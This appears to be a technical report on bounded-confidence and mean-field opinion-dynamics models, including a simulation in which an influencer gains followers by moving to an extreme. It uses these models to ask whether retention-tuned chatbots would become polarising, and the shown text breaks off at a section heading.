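# Do opinion models in which extremism wins followers predict that retention-driven AI chatbots will become polarising?

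## The question and the two bounded-confidence models

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they hear the opinions of others. Researchers from physics, mathematics and the social sciences write each person's opinion as a number, choose a rule for how people influence one another, and work out by proof or by computer where the population ends up. Everyone may come to agree, or the population may split into two camps or into dozens of small groups that no longer affect each other. The earliest models date from the 1950s. Most models include only people talking with each other, but some add a *source*, meaning an influencer, a news medium or another speaker whose position affects many people at once.

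In certain models with sources, a source that moves to an extreme position gains *followers*, that is, people currently attached to the source and pulled towards its position. The finding suggests a prediction about AI chatbots, which also talk with very many people and whose makers want those people to come back. The reasoning has three steps:

1. In a model of public opinion, sources with extreme positions gain followers.
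2. A company that tunes a chatbot for retention rewards it for gaining and keeping users.
3. So a chatbot tuned for retention will drift towards extreme positions.

The argument depends on how closely a follower in the model resembles a returning chatbot user. In the model, a source influences its followers through one position, which it shows to everybody. A chatbot talks to each user privately and can tailor its replies, so it may not have a single position. It could also hold extreme positions without dividing its users, so drifting to an extreme is not the same as being polarising. How much these differences matter depends on what the models assume and on distinguishing some easily confused terms.

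### What the terms mean

*Engagement* is how much people use a system, counted in messages, time or reactions. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as thirty days. Someone who asks a chatbot one question every Monday counts fully towards thirty-day retention but adds far less to engagement than someone who talks with it for six hours one night and never returns. The difference could matter for the inference about extremes, because replies that start a quarrel might bring in more messages that evening but fewer users the next month.

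In this literature, *extremism* means an opinion's distance from the centre of the opinion range, whether or not the opinion is true or linked to violence. *Fragmentation* is division into separate opinion groups, whether or not they are far apart or extreme. *Polarisation* is division into groups whose opinions are far apart.

Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) treat extremism, polarisation and fragmentation as separate phenomena in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field's models and data. On a scale from 0 to 1 with its centre at 0.5, if everybody holds the opinion 1, extremism is at its maximum and polarisation is zero. They call this "extreme consensus". If half the people hold 0 and half hold 1, extremism and polarisation are both at their maximum. If people sit in five tight groups at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the population is fragmented, but nobody is extreme and no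 two groups are far apart.

Others use these words differently. Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019), in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*, warn that the field has no settled terminology, and define polarisation as the existence of two distinct groups, which need not be at opposite extremes. Psychologists have long used "group polarization" for the tendency of people in a discussion to move further in a direction that some of them already favoured. That is a rise in extremism, but if a whole population moved in the same direction together, a political scientist would see no polarisation.

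The claim that chatbots will become "polarising" has at least two readings. It could mean that they will make users more extreme, or that they will drive users apart. A chatbot that pulled all its users towards one pole would raise extremism but could leave them closer together than they were. To drive them apart, it would have to move different users in different directions, or attract some people while putting off others.

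### The Hegselmann-Krause rule

The oldest models of opinion change rest on repeated averaging. Each person gives fixed weights to the opinions of others, takes the weighted average as a new opinion, and repeats this each round. If enough people give weight to enough others, everyone ends up with the same opinion. In 1964 R. P. Abelson observed that a very broad class of models led to universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two-humped distributions of opinion found in studies of divided communities.

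One answer is that people disregard opinions too far from their own. In *bounded-confidence models*, people move only towards opinions within a *confidence bound*, written ε, which is the largest distance between two people's opinions at which one still influences the other. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), two groups of researchers independently presented such models in 2000. One group consisted of Ulrich Krause, a mathematician in Bremen, and Rainer Hegselmann, a philosopher in Bayreuth. Krause had formulated the rule in papers of 1997 and 2000, and it became widely known through the simulations in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002).

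Under their rule everybody moves at once. In each round, every person looks up all the opinions that differ from their own by no more than ε, their own included, and adopts the plain average:

$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad I_i(t)=\{\,j:\ |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of person i in round t, I_i(t) is the set of people within that person's bound, and |I_i(t)| is the number of people in that set. The set changes as opinions move, which separates the rule from the older averaging models and makes it much harder to analyse. Hegselmann and Krause therefore did most of their work by simulation.

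Five people are enough to see it operate. Let their opinions be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and let ε be 0.25.

| Person | Start | Opinions within 0.25 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dan | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Eve | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Cleo and Dan, the two people nearest the middle, are 0.3 apart, which is just too far apart to influence each other, so each hears only from their own side. After the first round, Ada, Ben and Cleo are all within 0.25 of one another, and in the second they merge at 0.2. Dan and Eve have already merged at 0.8. The two groups are 0.6 apart, so no one's opinion can change any further.

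Whether this little society has become more polarised depends on the measure. It has fragmented into two camps with nobody left in between, which is enough for the definition that Noorazar and colleagues use. But one of the standard measures in the review by Starnini and colleagues falls from about 0.65 to 0.59, because Ada and Eve have moved in from the ends. This measure is a standard deviation scaled so that 0 means consensus and 1 means two equal camps at opposite ends. The average distance from the centre is 0.3 both before and after.

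The outcome also hangs on ε. If the same five people have a confidence bound of 0.35, Cleo and Dan can hear each other, and after five rounds all five agree on an opinion of about 0.43. (The average opinion at the start was 0.44. The small shift is no rounding error: as Lorenz notes, the Hegselmann-Krause rule does not in general preserve the average.)

Larger populations behave in much the same way. Hegselmann and Krause drew 625 opinions at random between 0 and 1 and ran the rule on them with three values of the bound ε. The runs ended with 38 separate opinions when ε was 0.01, two camps when it was 0.15, and full agreement when it was 0.25. Each run settled within fifteen rounds. Fifty runs from new random starts at each of forty values of ε confirmed that the number of groups falls from many to two to one as the bound widens. Hegselmann and Krause call the two-camp phase "polarisation",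 by which they mean that two camps survive, not that the camps are extreme.

Two camps can form even when the population starts with no gap in its opinions. Hegselmann and Krause traced this in a run with fifty opinions spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.2, where a chain of close neighbours connects one end of the scale to the other. People at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so averaging moves them towards the centre, and they bunch together on the way. A bunch counts for more in the average of anyone within ε of it, so people slightly below the centre drift down towards the lower bunch and people slightly above it drift up towards the upper one, until the chain breaks in the middle in the sixth round. The break is permanent because the rule never brings two neighbours in the order of opinions back into contact once they are more than ε apart.

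In *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence*, Song, Fontan and colleagues (2026) restate the general result, proved by other mathematicians, that the process always stops after finitely many rounds and that any two final opinions are either equal or more than ε apart. If ε is small, different final opinions can still be very close. In the run that ended with 38 opinions, for example, the population was heavily fragmented, but neighbouring groups hardly disagreed.

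### The Deffuant rule

The other model of 2000 came from Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their co-workers in France. It grew out of a project on European farm policy that needed to explain how farmers take up environmentally friendly practices, a decision people make after collecting many opinions. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) give several reasons why people might not bother to talk when their views are too far apart, including lack of understanding, conflicting interests and social pressure. They also suggest a second reading, in which ε stands for how unsure people are of their own view, so a person who is nearly certain considers only opinions close to their own.

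Their rule replaces the general round of averaging with chance meetings of two. At each step, two people drawn at random compare opinions. If they differ by more than ε, nothing happens. If they are within the bound, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the distance between them:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\mu\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad x_j\leftarrow x_j+\mu\,(x_i-x_j)$$

The fraction μ lies between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 the two meet exactly halfway.

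Suppose the same five people follow the Deffuant rule, with ε at 0.25 and μ at 0.5, and Ben (0.2) and Cleo (0.4) meet first. Both move to 0.3, so the five opinions are now 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Ben was the only person within Ada's reach, and he is now 0.3 away, so she will stay at 0 for good. Once Dan and Eve have met, there will be three groups, at 0, 0.3 and 0.8. If Ada had met Ben first, they would have settled at 0.1 and Cleo would have been left alone at 0.4. The order of meetings therefore matters under the Deffuant rule, at least in a group this small, whereas the Hegselmann-Krause rule always produces the same result from the same start.

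The size of the steps can also matter. With μ at 0.1, Ben and Cleo would have moved only to 0.22 and 0.38, and Ben would still have been within Ada's reach. Lorenz sets μ aside in the basic model, arguing that it affects only how long the process takes. Other studies that Starnini and colleagues review found that a small μ also affects the final groups. Slow movement keeps people in intermediate positions for longer, so they can draw outlying people inwards before contact is lost. Faster movement leaves more of the outlying people near the ends of the scale.

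In simulations with a thousand people or more, Weisbuch and colleagues found that one large group forms when ε is above about 0.3. Below this, the number of groups is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down, so a bound of 0.1 gives about five. In this model, a few people with a wider bound can undo the fragmentation, given time. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated a population of 200 in which 192 people had a bound of 0.2 and 8 had a bound of 0.4. Two groups formed near 0.35 and 0.75 and looked stable for a long time, but the eight people with the wider bound moved between them and slowly pulled both inwards. After some 12,000 meetings, the groups came within range of each other and merged.

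### Why averaging cannot produce a new extreme

Under both rules, a person's new opinion is an average of opinions that people already hold, so it cannot fall outside the range of those opinions. If the opinions in a population run from 0.3 to 0.6 today, they will always stay between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever ε is and whoever meets whom. The most extreme opinion can soften or stay where it is, but no more extreme one can appear.

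Individual people can still move outwards within those limits. Cleo started at 0.4, close to the centre, and finished at 0.2 because the only people she could hear were on her left. The average distance from the centre can even rise slightly under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, when a thinly populated middle loses people to a crowded flank. With one person at 0.5, one at 0.6 and three at 0.7, and ε at 0.1, the average rises from 0.14 to about 0.147. It cannot rise under the Deffuant rule, because two people who interact move towards each other by equal amounts. If they are on the same side of the centre, the sum of their distances from it stays the same, and if they are on opposite sides, the sum does not rise.

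These models explain how a population with a continuous spread of opinions can fragment into groups that stop influencing each other. For middling values of ε, they also explain a moderate kind of polarisation. They do not explain where extreme opinions come from. Ada's opinion of 0 survived in the Deffuant example, but she held it from the start.

Bounded confidence produces extremism only when modellers add something to it. One possible addition is repulsion, where people who disagree strongly push each other further apart. Starnini and colleagues note that this can carry opinions past the edge of the starting range, so modellers need extra rules to keep them on the scale. Unequal confidence is a milder addition because it keeps everyone within the starting range. Lorenz notes that when people differ in their confidence bounds, the average opinion can drift towards an extreme, and Hegselmann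 and Krause got a large camp near the right-hand edge by giving everyone more confidence in opinions to their right than to their left. The influencer simulation behind the inference about chatbots adds a source that can take up an extreme position and draw people after it. The simulation's tendency to extremes therefore cannot come from bounded confidence alone, and whether chatbots share that tendency depends on whether they resemble the added source.

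### How well the models fit data on people

The evidence is thin and mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe data on opinions as sparse compared with the many models, and note that reviewers have made the same complaint for more than a decade.

Two assumptions need testing: that people move towards the opinions they hear, and that this stops beyond some distance. The evidence supports the first reasonably well. In a 2016 experiment by Takács and co-workers, which Starnini and colleagues discuss, participants who saw opinions at some distance from their own moved towards them more often than away. But in a 2015 experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, in which participants stated an opinion and their confidence in it over several rounds, the most common response to another person's opinion was to keep one's own.

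The same experiment counts against the confidence bound. Whether participants kept their opinion, compromised or adopted the other person's depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, and the distance between their opinions had a negligible effect. By contrast, in a 2021 survey experiment on wealth redistribution, Balietti and co-workers found that people's opinions converged more when they felt close to the peer whose views they read. The review counts this as support for bounded confidence, but the support is loose, because feeling close to a peer is different from falling within a sharp cut-off on an opinion scale.

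The basic models fit national survey data poorly. Under both rules, everyone ends up fixed at one of a few exact positions. In the European Social Survey, which puts questions on an eleven-point scale to fresh samples of the population, opinion distributions on political topics often have five peaks: one in the middle, one at each end, and one between the middle and each end. These distributions change little from year to year, but panel studies, which follow the same people over time, show that individuals often change their answers. Adding random changes of opinion to a model can reproduce some of this, but the stability then comes as much from those random changes as from the confidence bound.

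Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, observe that few opinion models have been calibrated on real behaviour over time. They took 57 million tweets about climate change from 2022 and built a network of who retweeted whom for each three-week window. From these networks, they gave nearly 700,000 users a position on an axis from denial of climate change to support for climate action, then measured how positions changed from one window to the next. Users who strayed from either camp tended to drift back to it, and those near the middle of the axis tended to move to one side or the other. Users' positions kept fluctuating even inside the camps.

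For 576 users whom a language model had classified from the text of their own tweets, the positions matched the classification in 96 per cent of cases. The two poles are partly a product of the method, which uses accounts with known views to fix the axis. The pull back towards each camp is more informative, and it resembles the fragmented state of a bounded-confidence model with noise added. A confidence bound could cause this pull, but repulsion between the camps or loyalty to one's own side would have a similar effect, and the retweet data do not distinguish between these explanations.

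## Mean-field limits: treating millions of people as a density

Under the Deffuant rule, five people can end up in different groups depending on who meets first. In a population of millions, the effects of these chance meetings largely cancel out, so researchers can track the share of people who hold each opinion instead of each individual. The *mean-field limit* of a model is the equation for these shares as the number of people goes to infinity. Any claim about a chatbot with millions of users that is based on an opinion model relies, at least implicitly, on a limit of this kind.

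### From a list of opinions to a density

If N people hold opinions between 0 and 1, we can divide the scale into a hundred equal bins and count the share of people in each. With fifty people, most bins are empty and the histogram is ragged. With a million people whose opinions are independent random draws, the share in a bin expected to hold 1 per cent of them will typically be off by about a hundredth of a percentage point. As N grows, the bins can get narrower and the histogram approaches a smooth curve, the density P(x,t), where P(x,t)dx is the share of people whose opinions lie between x and x + dx at time t.

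Time needs rescaling too, because one Deffuant meeting changes only two opinions out of N, which barely moves the histogram. Modellers let one unit of time stand for N meetings, so each person takes part in two on average. Over that time, a huge number of tiny random changes add up to an almost predictable flow.

The last step is the hardest to justify. Computing the flow from the density alone requires assuming that people with opinions x₁ and x₂ meet as if they had been picked independently. This is false in a small group, because people who have already met have pulled each other closer. In a very large group, two people picked at random have almost certainly never met, and for a while they have no earlier partners in common either. As a result, if people's opinions are independent at the start, the opinions of any handful of people remain nearly independent later. Mathematicians call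 this property *propagation of chaos*.

Gómez-Serrano, Graham and Le Boudec (2010), in *The Bounded Confidence Model Of Opinion Dynamics*, gave what they believe is the first rigorous proof of this for the Deffuant model. They assume that starting opinions are drawn independently from one distribution (which they say can be relaxed), that all pairs are equally likely to meet, and that everybody has the same confidence bound and step size. People with the same opinion are then interchangeable.

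On a social network, people meet only their contacts, so two people with the same opinion may hear quite different things. *Analysis of mean-field approximation for Deffuant opinion dynamics on networks* (2022) studies an approximate density description for that case.

### The Deffuant model as gains and losses

Physicists were using the density equation well before the proof. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, wrote it for the case where two people who interact meet exactly halfway. In an equivalent form, it reads:

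$$\frac{\partial P(x,t)}{\partial t}=\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}\Bigl[P\bigl(x-\tfrac{r}{2},t\bigr)\,P\bigl(x+\tfrac{r}{2},t\bigr)-P(x,t)\,P(x+r,t)\Bigr]\,dr$$

The left side is how fast the density at opinion x changes. The integral covers every difference in opinion r, positive or negative, that is smaller in size than the confidence bound ε. Each product of two densities gives how often people with those two opinions meet. The first product is the gain, because people at x − r/2 and x + r/2 who meet both move to their midpoint, x. The second is the loss, because people at x leave when they meet someone at x + r. Since r takes both signs, the gain counts each meeting twice, once for each person who arrives. For example, a meeting between people at 0.3 and 0.5 removes one person from each of these opinions and adds two at 0.4.

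Gómez-Serrano and colleagues point out that earlier equations of this type were wrong by a factor of two, perhaps because they did not account for both people changing their opinions at once. The error affects how fast the groups form but not which groups form.

Ben-Naim and colleagues solved the equation numerically, starting from opinions spread evenly over the whole range. The outcome depends only on the ratio of the opinion range to the confidence bound. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their results for the first few groups are:

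| Range divided by bound | ε on a 0–1 scale | Final groups |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | above 0.5 | one |
| 2 to 3.74 | 0.27 to 0.5 | one large group in the centre, two tiny ones near the ends |
| 3.74 to 4.50 | 0.22 to 0.27 | two large groups, two tiny ones near the ends |
| 4.50 to 6.58 | 0.15 to 0.22 | as in the row above, plus a central group that is tiny at first and larger at higher ratios |

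Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later proved the result in the first row, that a bound above 0.5 always leads to full agreement when opinions start evenly spread. Tiny groups explain the apparent conflict between the second row and the simulations by Weisbuch and colleagues, in which a single large group formed whenever ε was above about 0.3. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that, for wide opinion ranges, large groups alternate with tiny ones about 10,000 times smaller. A simulation with a thousand people would usually miss a group that small, but in a country of fifty million it could have several thousand members.

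Like Ada in the five-person example, the members of the tiny outer groups started near the ends and lost contact when almost everyone else moved inwards.

The starting distribution matters as well as the bound. In one numerical experiment, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues modelled a company merger with two extremist factions and a group of undecided workers. Having 20 per cent of the workers undecided was enough for everybody to reach agreement.

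### The Hegselmann-Krause model with noise

People also change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with the opinions around them, and modellers represent this as noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, let each person move continuously towards everyone within the bound while making small random movements of size σ. The density, here written ρ, then follows a diffusion equation:

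$$\frac{\partial\rho(x,t)}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[\rho(x,t)\int_{|y-x|\le\varepsilon}(x-y)\,\rho(y,t)\,dy\right]+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2\rho(x,t)}{\partial x^2}$$

The integral adds up the signed distances between x and all opinions y within the bound, weighted by how many people hold each opinion. If most of these neighbours are below x, the integral is positive and people at x move down. Multiplying it by ρ(x,t) turns the pull on one person into a flow of people, and the derivative in front gives the difference between the flow into each point and the flow out of it. The last term is the noise, which lowers peaks and fills gaps, and does so faster when σ is larger.

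Wang and colleagues used the equation to explain a long-standing observation. In 2007, Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis conjectured that in large populations the Hegselmann-Krause rule leaves groups roughly two confidence bounds apart. The rough intuition is that a group collects people from about one bound on either side. To get a number, Wang and colleagues added a faint ripple with k waves to a perfectly even density and calculated how fast it would grow. The growth rate is proportional to

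$$\frac{\sin s}{s}-\cos s-\frac{\sigma^2}{4\varepsilon^3}\,s^2,\qquad s=2\pi k\varepsilon$$

The fastest-growing ripple should set the number of groups. Without noise, growth peaks at s ≈ 2.74, excluding ripples so fine that neighbouring groups would be close enough to influence each other. This gives 1/(2.29ε) groups, or between four and five when the bound ε is 0.1. Adding noise reduces the number of groups.

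The predicted gap of 2.29 bounds is close to the 2.2 found in simulations, and to the 2.155 that Ben-Naim and colleagues found between the large groups in the Deffuant model. "Roughly two" is therefore a fair summary, but exactly two is doubtful. Dey, Etesami and Gopalan (2025) argue in *The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann–Krause Model* that the average gap tends to exactly two bounds on an infinitely long scale, but their proof appears to be flawed. It treats the average length of an unbroken chain of neighbours as equal to the average number of people within one bound of a given person. In a dense population, the chain is far longer.

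Noise can also prevent groups from forming, or break them up. Wang and colleagues give two thresholds:

- If σ² is below 4ε³/3, an even spread of opinions is unstable and breaks up into groups.
- If σ² is above 2(ε + ε²/√3)/π, groups are unstable and dissolve.

For a bound of 0.1, these thresholds correspond to σ of about 0.037 and 0.26. Between these values, both states are possible, and the starting opinions can decide which one appears. In a simulation with σ at 0.5, a hundred people who all started at the same opinion soon spread across the whole scale.

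Mun and Rosenzweig (2026) have since proved, in *Phase transitions in Doi-Onsager, Noisy Transformer, and other multimodal models*, that the switch between the two states is abrupt when the confidence bound is small and gradual when it is large. This fits the earlier simulations, in which the jump faded as the bound grew.

These thresholds concern only fragmentation. Both papers simplify the mathematics by treating the opinion scale as a circle, so someone who drifts past 1 reappears at 0 and no opinion is more extreme than any other.

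### Why the average cannot drift by itself

In a Deffuant meeting, one person moves up by exactly as much as the other moves down:

$$\bigl[x_i+\mu(x_j-x_i)\bigr]+\bigl[x_j+\mu(x_i-x_j)\bigr]=x_i+x_j$$

Each meeting therefore leaves the average opinion unchanged, whatever the bound and whoever meets whom. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues show that this holds both in finite populations and in the limit, and that the standard deviation of opinions never rises. If polarisation is measured by the standard deviation, a population that follows the Deffuant rule can fragment but cannot become more polarised.

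If the average in such a population moves from 0.5 to 0.6, then either something outside the population has pulled it or people are not following the rule. Under the original Hegselmann-Krause rule, the average can move without outside influence, because people divide by different numbers of neighbours and their movements need not cancel. In the noisy version, everyone divides by the size of the whole population, so the pulls cancel and only noise can move the centre of an isolated group. For a group of n people, this random movement has variance σ²/n per unit of time. With σ at 0.05 and a million members, the centre typically moves by 0.00005 in one unit of time.

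A lasting drift towards one end therefore requires adding something to the model, such as a few influencers coupled to the density equation. A density description can include outside influence. *Scaling limits for continuous opinion dynamics systems* (2010) derives a mean-field limit for people who influence one another in pairs and analyses it with outside influences included.

### How long the limit stays accurate

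A proof for a fixed stretch of time may say little about the final state. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues bound the difference between the true probabilities for one person's opinion over time and those in the limit by

$$\frac{6\,(e^{2T}-1)}{N+1}$$

where T is the elapsed time and a difference of 2 is the largest possible. For a million people, the bound is about 0.00004 at T = 1 and 0.13 at T = 5. It passes 2 after about thirteen meetings per person, and from then on it guarantees nothing. The real error may be much smaller, but nobody has proved in general that the final groups in a large finite population match those in the limit. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues expect a close relation and call a formal proof "a formidable task".

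One obstacle is the sharp confidence bound. Suppose half the population is at 0.40, half is at 0.65, and ε is 0.25. The two halves merge if everybody starts slightly closer to the middle, but never interact if everybody starts slightly further out. Two practically identical starting densities can therefore end in either agreement or two camps.

Zhang and Mukherjee (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Boltzmann Mean-Field Limits for Anchored Binary Opinion Dynamics*, prove a limit that holds at all times for models in which each person has an *anchor*, a fixed private view that keeps pulling them back. Their proof requires that an interaction, on average, shrinks the difference between two copies of the population with the same anchors and the same random events, so that small errors die out. A sharp confidence bound does not meet this condition, so for the Deffuant rule they too have only a guarantee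 that weakens with time.

Their counterexample shows that the limit can be badly misleading without such a condition. When two people meet, a coin toss decides whose opinion both will hold. The distribution of opinions never changes in the limit, but in every finite population, however large, everyone eventually holds the same opinion. The limit still correctly gives the chance that a particular person holds a particular opinion, but once everyone agrees, its spread reflects uncertainty about which opinion they share rather than disagreement between people.

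How long the mean-field limit is known to hold depends on the model. In *The fractal geometry of opinion formation*, Cao and Cortez (2026) study a model in which people move away from the opinions they hear, and prove the limit for all times only when the steps in both directions are equally large. For the noisy Hegselmann-Krause model, *Mean-field approximation, Gibbs relaxation, and cross estimates* (2025) reports that the limit holds at all times if the attraction between people is weak enough.

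With stronger attraction, a population can stay in one arrangement for a very long time and then jump to another. Banerjee (2026), in *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds*, shows for a class of noisy models that the density equation can remain accurate for a time that grows exponentially with the number of people, and then fail. With millions of people, that time could easily exceed the length of any real debate. But the proof requires a smoother interaction than the Hegselmann-Krause cut-off. Separate groups can also drift together and merge, and *Formation of clusters and coarsening in weakly interacting diffusions* (2025) finds that the density equation does not capture this process.

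### What the limit allows one to say about millions of users

The mean-field limit removes sampling noise from a model of millions of users. If an effect in a simulation of two hundred people comes from the chance order in which they meet, it should disappear in the density equation. An effect that remains comes from the rule and the starting opinions, at least over the period for which the limit is accurate.

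The mean-field limit turns any rule that meets its conditions into an equation for a crowd, even a rule that nobody follows, so it is not evidence that the rule is right. Doubts about whether real people have a confidence bound are just as serious when the model covers millions of people.

The description also works only if people with the same opinion are interchangeable. If a chatbot's effect on users depended only on their current opinion, one extra term in the equation could represent it. But a chatbot's replies can also depend on the wording of a question, on earlier conversations and on what the user has said about their life. Zhang and Mukherjee handle one personal trait, an anchor, by following the density of pairs of opinion and anchor. The same method could in principle include more traits, but a conversation history has too many possible values for this to be practical. Suppose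 a hundred thousand users are at 0.6, and the chatbot's replies move some towards 0.7 and others towards 0.5, depending on their histories. The density of opinions doesn't show how many will move each way.

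## The influencer who gains followers by moving to an extreme

In this report, the claim that extreme sources gain followers rests on one simulation. In *Modelling opinion dynamics under the impact of influencer and media strategies* (*Scientific Reports*, 2023), Helfmann, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues added news media and social media influencers to a simulated population of ordinary people. They then moved a new influencer from the centre of the opinion space towards a far corner. The influencer started with no followers and finished with about 18 per cent of the population. In the abstract of their January 2023 preprint, they conclude that an influencer who wants more followers can benefit from becoming more extreme.

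### Three pulls on every person

An opinion in this model is a point in a plane. Its two coordinates could stand for a person's position on a scale from economic left to right and on another from libertarian to authoritarian. The basic set-up has two media and four influencers. Each person reads exactly one medium, which never changes, and follows exactly one influencer, whom they can replace at any time.

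Three forces act on person i, who reads medium m and follows influencer l:

$$dx_i=\Bigl[a\,(\bar x_i-x_i)+b\,(y_m-x_i)+c\,(z_l-x_i)\Bigr]dt+\sigma\,dW_i$$

Here x_i is the person's opinion, y_m is the position of the medium and z_l is the position of the influencer. x̄_i is a weighted average of everybody's opinions, in which someone at distance d from the person gets weight e^(−d). The last term is random noise. Helfmann and colleagues set a to 1, b to 2 and c to 4, so at the same distance an influencer pulls twice as hard as a medium and four times as hard as the weighted average.

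Suppose someone at the centre, (0, 0), reads a medium at (1, 1) and follows an influencer at (1, −1). The crowd's weighted average is also at the centre, so the crowd exerts no pull at first. The medium's pull is (2, 2) and the influencer's is (4, −4), which add up to (6, −2), so the person moves right and slightly down. If nobody else moved and there were no noise, they would come to rest at about (0.86, −0.29), where the three pulls cancel.

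The crowd's influence here fades gradually with distance, whereas in a bounded-confidence model it stops at ε. The pull of a person's own influencer grows in proportion to the distance between them. An influencer who moves to a far corner therefore pulls existing followers along, however far away they are, until they switch to someone else. The general framework also allows a sharp confidence bound, but Helfmann and colleagues did not use one in the newcomer's run.

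Influencers and media also move, but much more slowly than individuals, who cover most of the distance to their resting point in less than half a unit of time. Each influencer drifts towards the average opinion of their current followers, closing about a tenth of the gap per unit of time. Each medium drifts towards the average opinion of its readers at a tenth of that speed.

### How people change influencer

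A person with opinion x who reads medium m switches to influencer l at the rate

$$\Lambda_m^{\to l}(x,t)=\eta\;e^{-|z_l-x|}\;r(s),\qquad r(s)=\max(0.1,\;2s-1)$$

A rate of 0.5 means one such switch every two units of time on average. The first factor, η, sets the general pace. The second, closeness, equals 1 when the influencer and the person hold the same opinion and about 0.37 when their opinions are a distance of 1 apart.

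The third factor represents a platform's recommendation algorithm, which suggests accounts whose followers resemble the user. It depends on s, the share of the influencer's followers who read the same medium as the person. If the followers are split evenly between the two media, s is 0.5 and the factor is 0.1 for everybody. If three quarters of them read one medium, the factor is 0.5 for that medium's readers and 0.1 for the others. If all of them read one medium, the factor is 1 for that medium's readers and still 0.1 for the others.

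Specialising in one audience therefore does not reduce an influencer's recommendations. With two equally large audiences, the average factor is 0.1 for an evenly mixed following and 0.55 for a following drawn entirely from one medium. Once one medium's readers make up more than 55 per cent of the following, each extra reader of that medium also makes further ones easier to recruit.

The formula has no term for the centre of the opinion space, so an extreme position can attract people only through its distance from them or the mix of followers it produces.

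### The first run: two corners win and two lose

Before adding a newcomer, Helfmann and colleagues ran the model with 250 people scattered at random. The two media started at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each person was randomly assigned one to read. The four influencers started near (±1, ±1), one in each quadrant, and the people in each quadrant followed the influencer there. The pace of switching, η, was 15.

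The influencers quickly gathered their followers into four clusters. By time 0.4 the media had split these into roughly eight groups, one for each combination of medium and influencer. People then began to switch influencers, and by time 2 there were two mixed clusters, one near each medium. The influencers near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) had most of the followers. Those who started at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) had few left and were slowly moving towards them.

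All four influencers started about equally far from the centre, so extremism cannot explain why two won and two lost. Each winner had a medium next to them. Helfmann and colleagues also explain the result this way, saying that people prefer to be close to both their medium and their influencer, and those who are not may switch to an influencer who fits better.

The two clusters are also temporary. Helfmann and colleagues expect them to merge in the long run, but chose to study the earlier period, when opinions on a new topic are still forming.

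### From 250 people to a density

For the newcomer's run, Helfmann and colleagues used a partial mean-field model, which replaces the individuals with a density. There are too few influencers and media to average over, so each keeps its own position and equation.

People with the same opinion are not interchangeable here, because they may read different media or follow different influencers. The model therefore needs a separate density ρ for each of the eight combinations:

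$$\frac{\partial\rho_{m,l}}{\partial t}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta\rho_{m,l}-\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho_{m,l}\,F_{m,l}\bigr)+\sum_{l'\neq l}\Bigl(\Lambda_m^{\to l}\,\rho_{m,l'}-\Lambda_m^{\to l'}\,\rho_{m,l}\Bigr)$$

The first two terms on the right are noise and attraction, as in the noisy Hegselmann-Krause equation, but the force F now combines the pulls of the crowd, the medium and the influencer. The final sum represents switching, which adds to the density when people leave another influencer l′ for l and reduces it when people leave l. An influencer's share of followers is the total mass of their two densities, one for each medium.

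Helfmann and colleagues compared the two versions across 1,000 simulations of the first run, and the average results agreed closely even with only 250 people. The density version takes much less computation because the work no longer grows with the square of the population. It also gives the same result every time from the same starting point, which makes strategies easier to compare.

Their derivation relies on standard results about large populations. A later paper from the same group, *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders* (Zimper, Djurdjevac and colleagues, 2025), proves a result of this kind for a related model in which followers cannot switch leaders. It shows that, when the opinion space is bounded and the number of leaders is fixed, the leader's best strategy for a finite crowd converges to the best strategy for an infinite one as the number of followers grows. This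 supports the general method of using a density of followers to plan an influencer's moves, but the proof does not cover switching, which the newcomer needs in order to succeed.

### The newcomer's run

In this run, opinions start evenly spread over the whole space. The settings match the first run, except that η is 1 instead of 15, so people change influencer much less often. The two media and four influencers act on the population for five units of time. A fifth influencer then appears at (0, 0) with no followers and moves in a straight line at constant speed, reaching (1.5, 1.5) at time 10.

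The newcomer's share of the population rises from zero to about 0.18 and averages about 0.10 over the five units of time. A new cluster of people forms nearby.

The endpoint is 2.12 from the centre, further out than the starting position of any medium or other influencer. The upper-right medium started at a distance of 1.41 and can have moved only slightly. A follower who reads that medium would settle between about (1.1, 1.1) and (1.3, 1.3), depending on the pull of the crowd. The newcomer's move therefore draws some people outwards, beyond their medium, rather than only collecting people who already hold extreme views. Averaging among themselves could not have moved them there once the crowd had contracted.

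The run clearly shows that a moving source can pull part of a population towards an extreme. It provides much less evidence about whether the extreme position caused the gain in followers.

### What a share of 0.18 can be compared with

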